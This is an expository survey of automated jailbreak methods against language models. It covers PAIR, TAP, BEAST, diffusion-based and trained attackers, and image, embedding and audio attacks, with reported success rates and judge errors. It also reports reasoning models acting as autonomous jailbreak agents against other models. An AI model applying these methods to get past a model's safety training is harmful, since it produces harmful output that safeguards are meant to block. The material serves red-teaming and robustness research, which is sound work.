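GCG can reach a better prompt several tokens away only through intermediate prompts that each score better than the other candidates in their batch.

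A language model writes a whole prompt, token by token. If $c$ is its context, meaning everything it has read so far, the probability of a candidate with $n$ tokens is

$$q(x' \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\left(x'_i \mid c,\, x'_1, \dots, x'_{i-1}\right)$$

Almost any text has some probability under this rule, but fluent text that fits the instructions gets nearly all of it.

In the earlier example, no single word swap in "She bought a cold cat" helped an attacker who wanted a classifier to detect food. A language model asked for a similar sentence about food can write "She bought a hot dog" in one step. It can also change the length and word order, as in "Lunch was a hot dog from the stand."

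The scoring rule often changes too. An attacker who sees only a chat model's answers cannot compute the token-forcing loss, so a judge model rates how far each answer fulfils the request. That rating is closer to what the attacker wants than the probability of a cooperative opening. But it is coarse, because two flat refusals get the same rating even if one of the prompts was close to working.

If each proposal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the search needs $1/p$ proposals on average, regardless of the number of possible prompts. A proposer that succeeds one time in ten needs about ten queries, even though no computer could test every possible prompt.

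### PAIR and feedback in words

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an attack in which one language model, the attacker, writes prompts for another, the target. The attacker's instructions state the objective and give example prompts with explanations. After each failed attempt, the program adds the prompt, the target's answer and a judge's score to the attacker's context. The attacker then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt. The target receives only the new prompt, so PAIR is still a search for a single input.

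The target's reply partly replaces the gradient as a guide to how the prompt should change. Suppose a chatbot has been told not to reveal a pie's secret ingredient, and it replies that it cannot discuss recipes. The attacker model may infer that the word "recipe" caused the refusal and leave it out of the next prompt. This inference can be wrong, because the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the real cause.

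For each request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate streams of up to three attempts, or at most 90 queries, while GCG tested about 256,000 candidates. The table gives some of their results on 100 requests.

| Target | PAIR, success rate | PAIR, queries per success | GCG, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | no access to weights |
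| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | no access to weights |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none succeeded | no access to weights |

The query counts exclude failed searches, each of which used all 90 queries. Including them raises the number of queries per success from 10 to about 22 on Vicuna and from 56 to about 2,200 on Llama 2. PAIR still needed far fewer queries than GCG on both models.

Query counts also exaggerate the difference in effort between GCG and PAIR. GCG used over 25,000 times as many queries as a successful PAIR search on Vicuna, but took only about 190 times as long (1.8 hours versus 34 seconds). Each PAIR query requires the attacker to write a prompt, the target to write an answer of up to 150 tokens, and the judge to read both. A GCG candidate needs only one forward pass over a short sequence, and a graphics processor can handle many candidates at once.

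Most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt in a stream. In streams of more than 50 attempts, performance dropped because the attacker model began to repeat itself. Chao and colleagues therefore chose many short streams over a few long ones. These results suggest that much of PAIR's success comes from drawing many samples from a good proposal distribution, and less from refining any one prompt.

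### TAP and pruned branches

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presents TAP, an attack that pursues several lines of refinement at once and drops the weak ones. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search over prompts, in which one model proposes prompts and another scores them. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker model writes four variations of every prompt still in the search, using that prompt's own history of attempts and answers.
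2. An evaluator model removes variations that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. The ten prompts with the highest scores go on to the next round.

With ten rounds, the search could send up to 340 prompts to the target: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight. On Llama 2, where almost every search failed, it sent only 66 on average.

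The second step is included because an attacker model can easily drift off topic. For the chatbot with the secret ingredient, a prompt asking for some other pie recipe would get a friendly but useless answer. Removing such prompts early saves queries and helps keep the good ones. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo by switching off one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Success rate | Queries per request |
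|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Without the filter, off-topic prompts can take all ten places at the end of a round and push out every on-topic prompt. The version without branching, which is close to PAIR, did much worse despite sending more queries, so choosing among alternatives helps, even if long chains of refinement don't.

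PAIR succeeded on 44% of the requests to GPT-4 Turbo. On Vicuna, TAP and GCG both reached 98%, and TAP needed only about 12 queries. On Llama 2, TAP reached 4% and GCG reached 54%. Chao and colleagues later measured only 2% for GCG on Llama 2, with different requests and a stricter judge, which weakens this comparison as evidence for gradients. But GCG scored well above 4% on Llama 2 in most other tests, including those by Zou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. GCG probably finds weaknesses in Llama 2 that prompted language models miss, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

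### Sampling from the target's own probabilities

An attacker who can see the target's token probabilities, but not its weights, can combine fluent proposals with the token-forcing loss. BEAST, an attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, does this by building a suffix from left to right. It keeps $k$ unfinished suffixes and draws $k$ possible next tokens for each from the target model's predictions. It then computes the loss for all $k^2$ extended suffixes and keeps the best $k$.

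With $k = 15$ and a 20-token suffix, this takes 4,275 tests, about a sixtieth as many as GCG uses. Cardoso and colleagues point out that one forward pass both scores a candidate and provides the probabilities for its next token.

The attacker can trade speed for a higher success rate by changing $k$. On Vicuna, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests with 10 seconds per request, 89% with one minute and 98% with 2.65 minutes. The best of the other methods compared reached 46% with one minute. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and judged success by the absence of standard refusal phrases, which is a lenient test.

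BEAST never changes a token after placing it. If an early choice turns out badly, the search can recover only if the beam contains other suffixes that started differently. BEAST also proposes each token based only on the text to its left, so it cannot choose a token to suit what comes after it.

### A diffusion model as proposer

A diffusion language model has neither limitation. It learns to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides of them, so it can suggest a token for any position at any time.

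*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the gradient in GCG's loop with such a model. The search starts with 80 masked positions. At each step it picks 20 of them, masks each in turn and takes the diffusion model's 32 most probable tokens there, which gives 640 possible swaps. It tests 64 of these swaps on the target and keeps the best. A run of the maximum 800 steps takes 51,200 tests, a fifth of GCG's number.

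The score combines the token-forcing loss with a penalty for text to which the target assigns low probability. Early in the search, most positions are still masked, and an ordinary language model cannot process masks. The diffusion model therefore fills all the gaps in one quick pass to make a rough draft. The target scores this draft, and the search then keeps only the new token and discards the rest.

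The table gives the success rates on 48 requests, with up to an hour of computation for each attack.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request without an attack | 4% | 4% | 52% | 4% |
| PAIR | 4% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| TAP | 6% | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| GCG | 0% | 69% | 77% | 4% |
| Diffusion proposals | 85% | 98% | 100% | 71% |

The results for GCG are probably too low. To save memory, the researchers stored the target models' weights at four bits each, which seems to make token gradients less accurate. Without this compression, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests on Llama 3 8B. The diffusion attack also had an extra stage that generated full answers to its promising prompts and used other models to choose the best. A similar selection step gave RAILS most of its success, so part of the diffusion attack's lead may come from selection rather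 than the proposals. Its lead over GCG on Llama 3 8B is still large enough that selection alone may not explain it.

On Mistral, PAIR did worse than sending the original request unchanged. Rewriting a request can make it milder, so the target gives a harmless answer. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* calls this loss a jailbreak tax and tries to avoid it by forcing the target's answer to begin with a fixed restatement of the original request.

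### Learning from suffixes that GCG found

A prompted attacker model starts from general knowledge of language, but an attacker can also train a model to propose prompts using ones that have already worked. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) took their training data from GCG after noticing how many candidate suffixes it discards.

GCG returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun found that such a suffix can fail because its loss is low on average but high for the first target token, so the model opens with a refusal and continues refusing. Many suffixes with a higher overall loss do work. When they kept every candidate from the search and tried them all, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 20% to 77% of 30 requests. Trying thousands of suffixes instead of one is a large advantage in itself, but the search also found many that worked, with an average of about 12,300 for each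 request that the attack broke.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 318 requests to write such suffixes when given a request. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), each request contributed 200 successful suffixes, which kept the data balanced. On 100 new requests to Llama 2, the success rate was 83% with 50 sampled suffixes per request and 99% with 200. At 200 samples, about 11 suffixes worked for each broken request, so a single sample succeeded only about 5% of the time. This hardly matters because the model wrote 200 suffixes in about four seconds, while GCG needed more than an hour per request.

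GCG with all its candidates succeeded on only 16% of the same requests. This comparison is biased against GCG, because Liao and Sun deliberately chose 56 of the 100 test requests from those on which this version of GCG had already failed. The trained model still succeeded on nearly all of them, so GCG's search had missed suffixes that work.

The model's suffixes look like gibberish, as GCG's do. A language model writes readable prompts only if its training or instructions lead it to.

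### Alternating search and training

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained an attacker without using the target's gradients at any stage. Their method alternates between two steps. In the search step, it looks for a suffix $s$ for each request $r$ that does well on the loss and that the attacker model would itself be fairly likely to write:

$$s^*(r) \approx \arg\min_{s} \; \mathcal{L}(r, s) + \lambda \, \ell_\theta(s \mid r)$$

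Here $\mathcal{L}$ contains the token-forcing loss, which gives more weight to the first target tokens, and a penalty for unreadable text. $\ell_\theta$ is the negative log-probability of the suffix under the attacker model, which has weights $\theta$. In the training step, the method adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability of the suffixes it has found.

The search resembles BEAST, except that the attacker model, not the target, proposes the candidate tokens. It extends four unfinished suffixes at a time, trying 48 candidate tokens for each. Every round of training improves the proposals for the next search, which then finds better suffixes to train on. Paulus and colleagues compared the search step with AutoDAN, a search for readable suffixes that does use token gradients and tests over 40 times as many candidates per token. Their suffixes were worse than AutoDAN's at the start of training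 but later matched or surpassed them.

Paulus and colleagues conclude that token gradients are not crucial, especially when the suffix has to be readable, because that requirement already rules out most tokens. Their success rates only partly support this conclusion.

| Method | Vicuna 7B, 1 try | Vicuna 7B, 10 tries | Llama 2 7B, 1 try | Llama 2 7B, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 33.4% | 87.5% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
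| AdvPrompter, pretrained on suffixes for Vicuna 13B | 35.6% | 85.6% | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| GCG, separate search per request | 99.1% | not tested | 23.7% | not tested |

GCG was evaluated on the requests it had optimized for, while the trained attacker was tested on new ones. A single GCG suffix was far more likely to work than one from the trained attacker. On Llama 2, the attacker did well only after initial training on an easier model. When working suffixes are rare, early searches give the attacker few examples to learn from.

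These success rates come from a check for refusal phrases, which can be wrong. Paulus and colleagues describe a case where a suffix turned a request for help bullying someone into a request for help recognizing bullying, and the check counted the harmless answer as a success. A stricter judge lowered the rates by 10 to 15% but did not change how the methods ranked.

### Spreading the cost of training

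Training moves most of the computation to before the first attack. If training costs $C$ and each later prompt costs $c$, the average cost over $n$ requests is

$$\frac{C}{n} + c$$

Paulus and colleagues needed about 16 hours on two A100 processors to train an attacker against a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained attacker then wrote a suffix in one to two seconds, while a GCG search took about 20 minutes in their tests. Spread over ten requests, the training time is 97 minutes per request, far longer than a GCG search. The two methods break even at about 50 requests, or 100 if each GCG search ran on only one processor. Over 1,000 requests, the attacker takes about a minute per request, including training.

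This matters for adversarial training, where one pass through 10,000 requests would have taken GCG about 535 days, while a trained attacker could write 10,000 suffixes in a little over four hours. Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned target models on such suffixes and found that the models became much more resistant to the same attacker. This result doesn't establish whether they would also resist a differently trained attacker or GCG. The attacker may also need retraining once the target has changed, which adds another $C$.

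### Rewarding success directly

Reinforcement learning skips the search for example suffixes. The attacker model writes prompts, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write the ones that earned more. If $q_\theta$ is its proposal distribution and $R(x)$ the reward for prompt $x$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}\left[R(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}\left[R(x) \, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\right]$$

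The right side contains no derivative of $R$, so the target can be a black box and the reward can come from a judge. The method still uses gradients, but they are taken with respect to the attacker model's weights, which are continuous, so the discreteness of the tokens is not an obstacle.

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, applied this to text classifiers. They trained a paraphrasing model with the reward

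$$r = 0.5 \left(1 - p(y \mid x')\right) + 0.5 \, M(x, x')$$

where $p(y \mid x')$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label after paraphrasing. $M$ measures whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, as judged by a separate model. Suppose the original is "The film was good." If "I enjoyed this movie" lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.3 and scores 0.9 on mutual implication, its reward is 0.8. "The film was bad" might lower the probability to 0.01, but it would score close to zero on mutual implication and earn only about 0.5.

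Attacks on chat models are harder to train with reinforcement learning. If no sampled prompt succeeds, every reward is zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero and the attacker learns nothing. Paulus and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in place of their alternating method, but it did not produce an effective attacker.

When training succeeds, it tends to narrow the range of prompts the attacker model writes. The expected reward is highest when the model always writes the prompt with the highest reward, so the objective doesn't favour variety. Chance narrows the range further, because the model uses a pattern more often after it happens to succeed early, which leaves equally good patterns fewer chances to succeed.

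A common remedy is to penalize the attacker model for moving away from its original distribution $q_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, the best possible proposal distribution is

$$q^*(x) \propto q_0(x) \, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally likely at first and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value Kassem and Saad used to keep their paraphrases coherent, the better kind ends up with 73% of the probability. With $\beta = 0.02$, it gets more than 99.99%, and the other kind almost disappears, even though it works almost as well.

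An attacker model that has collapsed to a few strategies can still have a high success rate. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning in 2025 that had only a billion parameters and succeeded against much larger models, but settled on recognizable strategies such as repetition. The number of different prompts that work therefore matters as much as the success rate to a developer who wants a list of weaknesses to repair. Liao and Sun report both, and sample suffixes with a method that penalizes similarity between suffixes.

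### How much the attacker's ability matters

If a prompted attacker's success depends on the quality of its proposals, a more capable model should attack better. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and recorded the best attack's success rate for each pair. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

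An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and the target's scores as fractions, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, the median trend across targets was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73 \left(\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\right) - 0.79$$

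The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The formula predicts that it would have a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equally capable target and 9% against one that scores 80%. A fixed attacker, human or machine, would therefore succeed less often as targets improve, and a developer who keeps using last year's attacker may think a new model is robust when the attacker is just too weak to break it.

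Newer models are more capable, but their developers have probably also improved their safety training, so the trend doesn't prove that ability itself protects a model. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than would be expected from their scores, which suggests that safety training is a separate cause. The formula also doesn't account for specialized training, which can turn a small model into a strong attacker. But Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

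General ability is not enough to make a model an effective attacker either. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine targets, with 70 harmful requests and ten messages per conversation. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a fully harmful answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71%. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, did so for only 13%. It often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes it misunderstood its role and argued against the harmful request.

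The study's headline figure of 97% is the share of requests for which at least one of the 36 pairs succeeded at some point. Results varied widely by target. The four attackers together obtained a fully harmful answer from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3% of requests and from DeepSeek-V3 on 90%.

### Attackers that refuse and judges that err

Many capable models decline to write attacks. When Chao and colleagues tested attackers against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 succeeded 69% of the time and the much smaller Vicuna itself 78%. They suspect GPT-3.5's safety training is partly responsible. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation once it detected that the attack had worked. Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned all their attackers to stop refusing, which requires access to the attacker model's weights. A search with an unmodified model can therefore fail because the model didn't fully attempt the attack,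 and this can't be determined from the success rate alone.

The judge is another source of error. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 answers. GPT-4 misclassified 16% of the failures as successes and missed 7% of the successes. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, misclassified 7% of the failures and missed 47% of the successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false successes the worse error.

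These errors affect the search as well as the final count. A false success stops PAIR before it has found a working prompt, and a missed success makes it abandon one that works. The errors don't seem to be independent. If they were, a judge with a false-success rate of 7% would score at least one of 90 harmless answers as a success more than 99% of the time, but PAIR's success rate on Claude 2 was 0% after about 9,000 answers. The judge evidently doesn't score plain refusals as successes, so its errors probably come from borderline answers, such as helpful replies to a softened request.

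A better judge would not necessarily give PAIR better prompts. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge and kept the same attacker, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed, but the choice of the single most promising prompt improved. An evaluator can therefore generate prompts with an inexpensive judge and have a better one check all the answers afterwards.

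### Where gradients still help

When a hosted model returns only text, attackers cannot compute gradients, so they already use language models to propose prompts instead. These prompts are readable, so they also pass a perplexity filter that blocks GCG. Such a filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, a perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate to zero on every target but had no effect on the diffusion attack, whose loss included readability.

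The same preference for readable text limits what these proposers can find. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability a model gives each token, averaged geometrically over the text. Paulus and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 12 for their attacker's suffixes against Vicuna and about 91,000 for GCG's. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so GCG's tokens are, on average, even less likely than uniform guesses. At that perplexity, a language model would write a particular 20-token suffix about once in $10^{99}$ attempts. Sampling could not realistically produce such a suffix unless the model had learned from examples, as Liao and Sun's did.

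Whether this gap matters depends on the target. If a model fails on both readable and unreadable prompts, the proposer that needs the fewest queries is the better tool. Llama 2 seems to have weaknesses that GCG finds but prompted attackers rarely do, while on Llama 3 8B the diffusion attack found many prompts that GCG missed. Gradient-based attacks may also become less effective as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that GCG succeeds less often on larger Qwen2.5 models. An evaluator with access to the weights has good reason to run both kinds of search, and can use the results of one to train the other.

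## The same language model attacked through images, embeddings and text

When every text attack on a model fails, either no text of the allowed length works or the searches missed one that does. Researchers can look for evidence by attacking the same model through an input that is easier to search. Some chat models accept images, where gradient descent works well, and anyone with a model's weights can feed it vectors that don't belong to any token.

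### Images and text in 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made this comparison in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), shortly before GCG appeared. They tried to make chat models output a toxic phrase of one to three tokens in an otherwise harmless conversation. The text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could choose 30 tokens of the user's message. An attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the answer.

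On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. ARCA had reached 84% on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, Vicuna's base model. Someone who saw only these results could reasonably have concluded that Vicuna's extra training had made it robust.

The researchers then attacked models that also read images. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. The whole calculation is differentiable, so an attacker can lower the token-forcing loss by running PGD on the pixels. With up to 500 steps and practically no limit on the change to the image, PGD succeeded in every case on all three systems.

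Two of those systems, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, contain Vicuna. MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna with its weights unchanged, while LLaVA's developers trained it further, so MiniGPT-4 is the cleaner comparison. The results on MiniGPT-4 show that Vicuna's training had not removed the toxic behaviour, even though the text attacks rarely triggered it.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compares the two kinds of input more evenly. An image takes up 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input, so the researchers gave the text attack 32 tokens. They optimized both inputs to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They paired each input with each of 40 harmful instructions and checked ten answers to each instruction by hand. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

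| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimized text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Optimized image, budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimized image, no budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The unlimited image did best in every category, although the text search used about 12 times as much computation. Even the small-budget image reached a lower loss than the text. But a lower loss did not always make the model more harmful. On a separate set of 1,225 prompts, the model wrote toxic text 53.6% of the time with the small-budget image and 54.8% with the optimized text.

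The text search was a version of AutoPrompt, which GCG soon outperformed. The researchers themselves warned that better discrete search might narrow the gap.

### Embeddings that never become text

An attacker with the weights can also skip the image encoder and optimize the language model's input vectors directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, add a few vectors $e$ after the embeddings of a harmful request and repeat the update

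$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}\right)$$

The attack changes all the added vectors at once and never projects them onto tokens. It also doesn't limit how far the vectors can move, whereas the embedding attacks that developers use in training, in methods such as *MixAT* (2025), stay close to the original embeddings.

When the researchers optimized separate vectors for each request, the attack eventually succeeded on every request to Llama 2 and Mistral and on at least 99.4% of those to Vicuna. The target opening appeared after 9 steps on average, so the researchers estimated that the attack was about 10,000 times as fast as comparable text attacks. The test for success was lenient, since it required only that one answer during the optimization contain no standard refusal phrase.

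Users of a hosted chatbot cannot run the embedding attack because the service accepts text or images, not vectors. People who download an open model can, but they can also remove its safety training by fine-tuning it. For them, the main advantage of the embedding attack is that it takes fewer steps and less memory. Schwinn and colleagues optimized one set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on new requests. The attack reached an 88.8% success rate after 30 steps, while fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach the same rate. The attack also needed only a quarter of the memory. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) changes the embeddings of the existing prompt instead of adding vectors, so the visible text stays the same. This method also requires open weights.

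*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) points to another possible attack route. Some systems insert retrieved documents into the model as vectors rather than text, so whoever controls the retrieval could control those vectors.

Embedding attacks can also test whether a model still contains information it was trained to forget. Schwinn and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of their questions correctly, and the altered one answered 3.6%. Under attack, the altered model answered 30.9% correctly at least once. It also answered 27.8% correctly at least once when they sampled 100 answers per question without an attack, so repeated tries may explain much of the recovery.

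Embedding attacks have also broken models trained specifically to resist attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful text. In the original tests, embedding attacks succeeded on only 15.7% of requests to a Mistral model trained this way and 9.6% of requests to a Llama 3 model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the optimizer and the starting vectors, then to 100% for both models by also checking 20 answers during each attack.

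A continuous search can also miss attacks that exist if its settings are poor. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the unlimited embedding attack as a sanity check, since a model that appears to withstand it has probably faced a badly tuned version. But the attack also reached 100% success on ordinary versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, so it cannot show which of them is better protected against text attacks.

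### From embeddings to text

Carlini and colleagues argued from their results that better searches might also find harmful prompts for text-only models.

1. Some sequences of input vectors make these models produce harmful output.
2. Text attacks often miss prompts that are known to work.
3. A better text attack may therefore succeed on the same models.

The image and embedding attacks strongly support the claim about vectors. The claim about missed prompts relies on a brute-force test on GPT-2, in which both text attacks usually failed to find prompts known to exist.

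The conclusion still does not strictly follow, and they called it a conjecture. It also assumes that when some vectors produce an output, some text probably can too. That assumption can fail. In the earlier two-token example, the vector halfway between the tokens has a loss of zero but neither token does, so an attacker limited to real tokens would fail however well they searched.

For Vicuna, the conjecture proved correct within weeks, when GCG succeeded on almost every harmful request. Confirming it for Llama 2 took longer, but later searches such as functional homotopy also succeeded on almost every request. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked reasoning models with an optimized embedding, found no tokens with the same effect. This is weak evidence that none exist, because a search can miss tokens that work, as ARCA's did on Vicuna.

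Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how attacks through vectors relate to attacks through text. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, producing 65 versions with different degrees of protection. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six attacks that changed embeddings, other internal states or weights. Each attack had to work across questions, so a set of vectors could not simply contain the answer to one.

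Models that were weaker against embedding attacks also tended to be weaker against text attacks, but the relationship was less clear for a set of unpublished text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The success of those attacks still correlated clearly with the success of attacks that removed some of the model's weights or fine-tuned it on harmless text. Among nine models, most of them trained against harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation, though nine are too few to rule one out. The 65 versions all come from one model, and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

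A correlation also doesn't establish that working text exists for a particular model. Llama 3 8B answered 70% of the biology questions correctly before training with the circuit-breaker method and 26% afterward, which is close to guessing. The best text attack raised this only to 28%, while the best attack on the model's internals or weights raised it to 66%. Much of the ability was evidently still recoverable, but these figures don't show whether the text attacks failed because no working text exists or because the search didn't find it.

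### How much a prompt can carry

The main objection to the inference from images to text is that an image gives the attacker far more to work with. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token suffix carries

$$20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 299 \text{ bits}$$

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits, roughly 4,000 times as many. Limiting the change in each value to 16/255 leaves at most 33 options per value, or about 760,000 bits in total. The difference remains when the image and text take up the same number of positions, as in the MiniGPT-4 experiment, because each image position holds a vector with thousands of continuous entries, while each text position holds one of 32,000 vectors.

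The objection is decisive for some targets. If a model always chooses its most probable next token, each prompt has exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible 20-token suffixes and $32{,}000^{21}$ possible sequences of 21 tokens. If the rest of the prompt is fixed, the suffixes can produce at most one in 32,000 of those sequences. An image that makes the model output a long random string is therefore poor evidence that a short suffix could do the same.

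A harmful answer is a much easier target because many different wordings would count. If each suffix had an independent one-in-a-million chance of making the model comply, about $10^{84}$ of the $10^{90}$ possible suffixes would work. Real suffixes are not independent, and good safety training might make the model refuse whatever the suffix. In that case, the model's robustness would come from its training, not from the number of bits in the suffix.

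Bit counts also don't explain ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna, because the attacker controlled 30 tokens, or 449 bits, while the targets had at most three tokens, or 45 bits.

A broader version of the objection doesn't depend on counting bits. An image or a free embedding may put the model into internal states that no short text produces. If the model's safety training used only text, it may never have covered those states. A successful image attack would then reveal a real weakness in the model, but one that attackers limited to text could not exploit.

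### Measuring capacity and search

Fort measured how much output an attacker can control through each kind of input. He chose random target tokens and found how many a model could be made to produce with a 50% success rate. Suppose each input position carries $b$ bits and controls $\kappa$ output tokens. The number of input bits needed per output bit is then

$$\chi = \frac{b}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

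On a 70-million-parameter model, an attacker could control about 24 output tokens by changing the embedding at one position. An attacker who could only replace tokens had to change about 8 to control one output token, so the embedding attack was about 200 times as strong per position. But an embedding of 512 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, carries about 525 times as many bits as a token. Per bit, the embedding attack was weaker, requiring 21.7 input bits to control one output bit, compared with 8.3 for the token attack.

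In this experiment, the difference in capacity more than explains the gap, because tokens were the more efficient input per bit. That comparison depends on how many of the 16 bits matter to the model. If only about six did, the two inputs would be equally efficient.

The search method may still have limited the text attack. By the counting argument, an attacker who wants to be able to force any target needs at least one input bit per output bit, and the text attack used about eight. Fort chose the best token at each position from left to right and never revised it, so a better search might have needed fewer input bits. At his measured rate, a three-token target takes about 25 input tokens, fewer than the 30 that ARCA had on Vicuna. The comparison is rough, because Fort's model was much smaller and had no safety training, but it is further evidence that ARCA did not fail because it had too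 few tokens.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Chameleon, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that also turns images into tokens, using 1,024 tokens from a fixed list for each image. This conversion has no useful gradient, so they trained a small network to approximate it with a continuous function. One version of the network produced mixtures of tokens, and the other produced embeddings directly. They optimized a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests and compared the results with GCG, which optimized 20 text tokens over 200 steps.

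| Attack | Success with the approximation | Success with real image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image, through token mixtures | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Image, through embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |

GCG reached 63.8%, so even with the approximation, the better image attack succeeded on only six more of the 80 requests. With real image tokens, it did worse than GCG, although an image has about 50 times as many tokens as the suffix. The extra tokens helped little once rounding had undone much of the optimization. An attack that tested its images with the real tokens at every step, as relaxations for text do, might have kept more of its success.

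*White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also found that optimizing more tokens didn't help. Two images gave the attacker more tokens to optimize than one image and a text, so the researchers expected them to work better. But with two images, the model more often repeated its cooperative opening or stopped right after it, possibly because its training had rarely included two images with one text.

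Continuous attacks also work on newer models that accept sound. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added small changes to recordings and reached an 87% success rate on Qwen3-Omni. When they updated only the quarter of the recording with the largest gradients at each step, the rate was still 86%. The attack could choose a different quarter each time, so this result doesn't show that changing one fixed quarter is enough. When they optimized the whole recording first and then removed most of the changes, the attack stopped working. They compared their method with earlier audio attacks, not with a text search, so it is unclear how well Qwen3-Omni would resist a text search of similar strength.

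There is also some evidence that the protection from text-based training extends to states reached by images, at least for some attacks. After Rando and colleagues applied circuit-breaker training to Chameleon using only text, image attacks succeeded on at most 3.8% of requests and GCG on 10.0%. However, the image attacks may also have failed because of poor settings, as the first embedding attacks on circuit breakers did.

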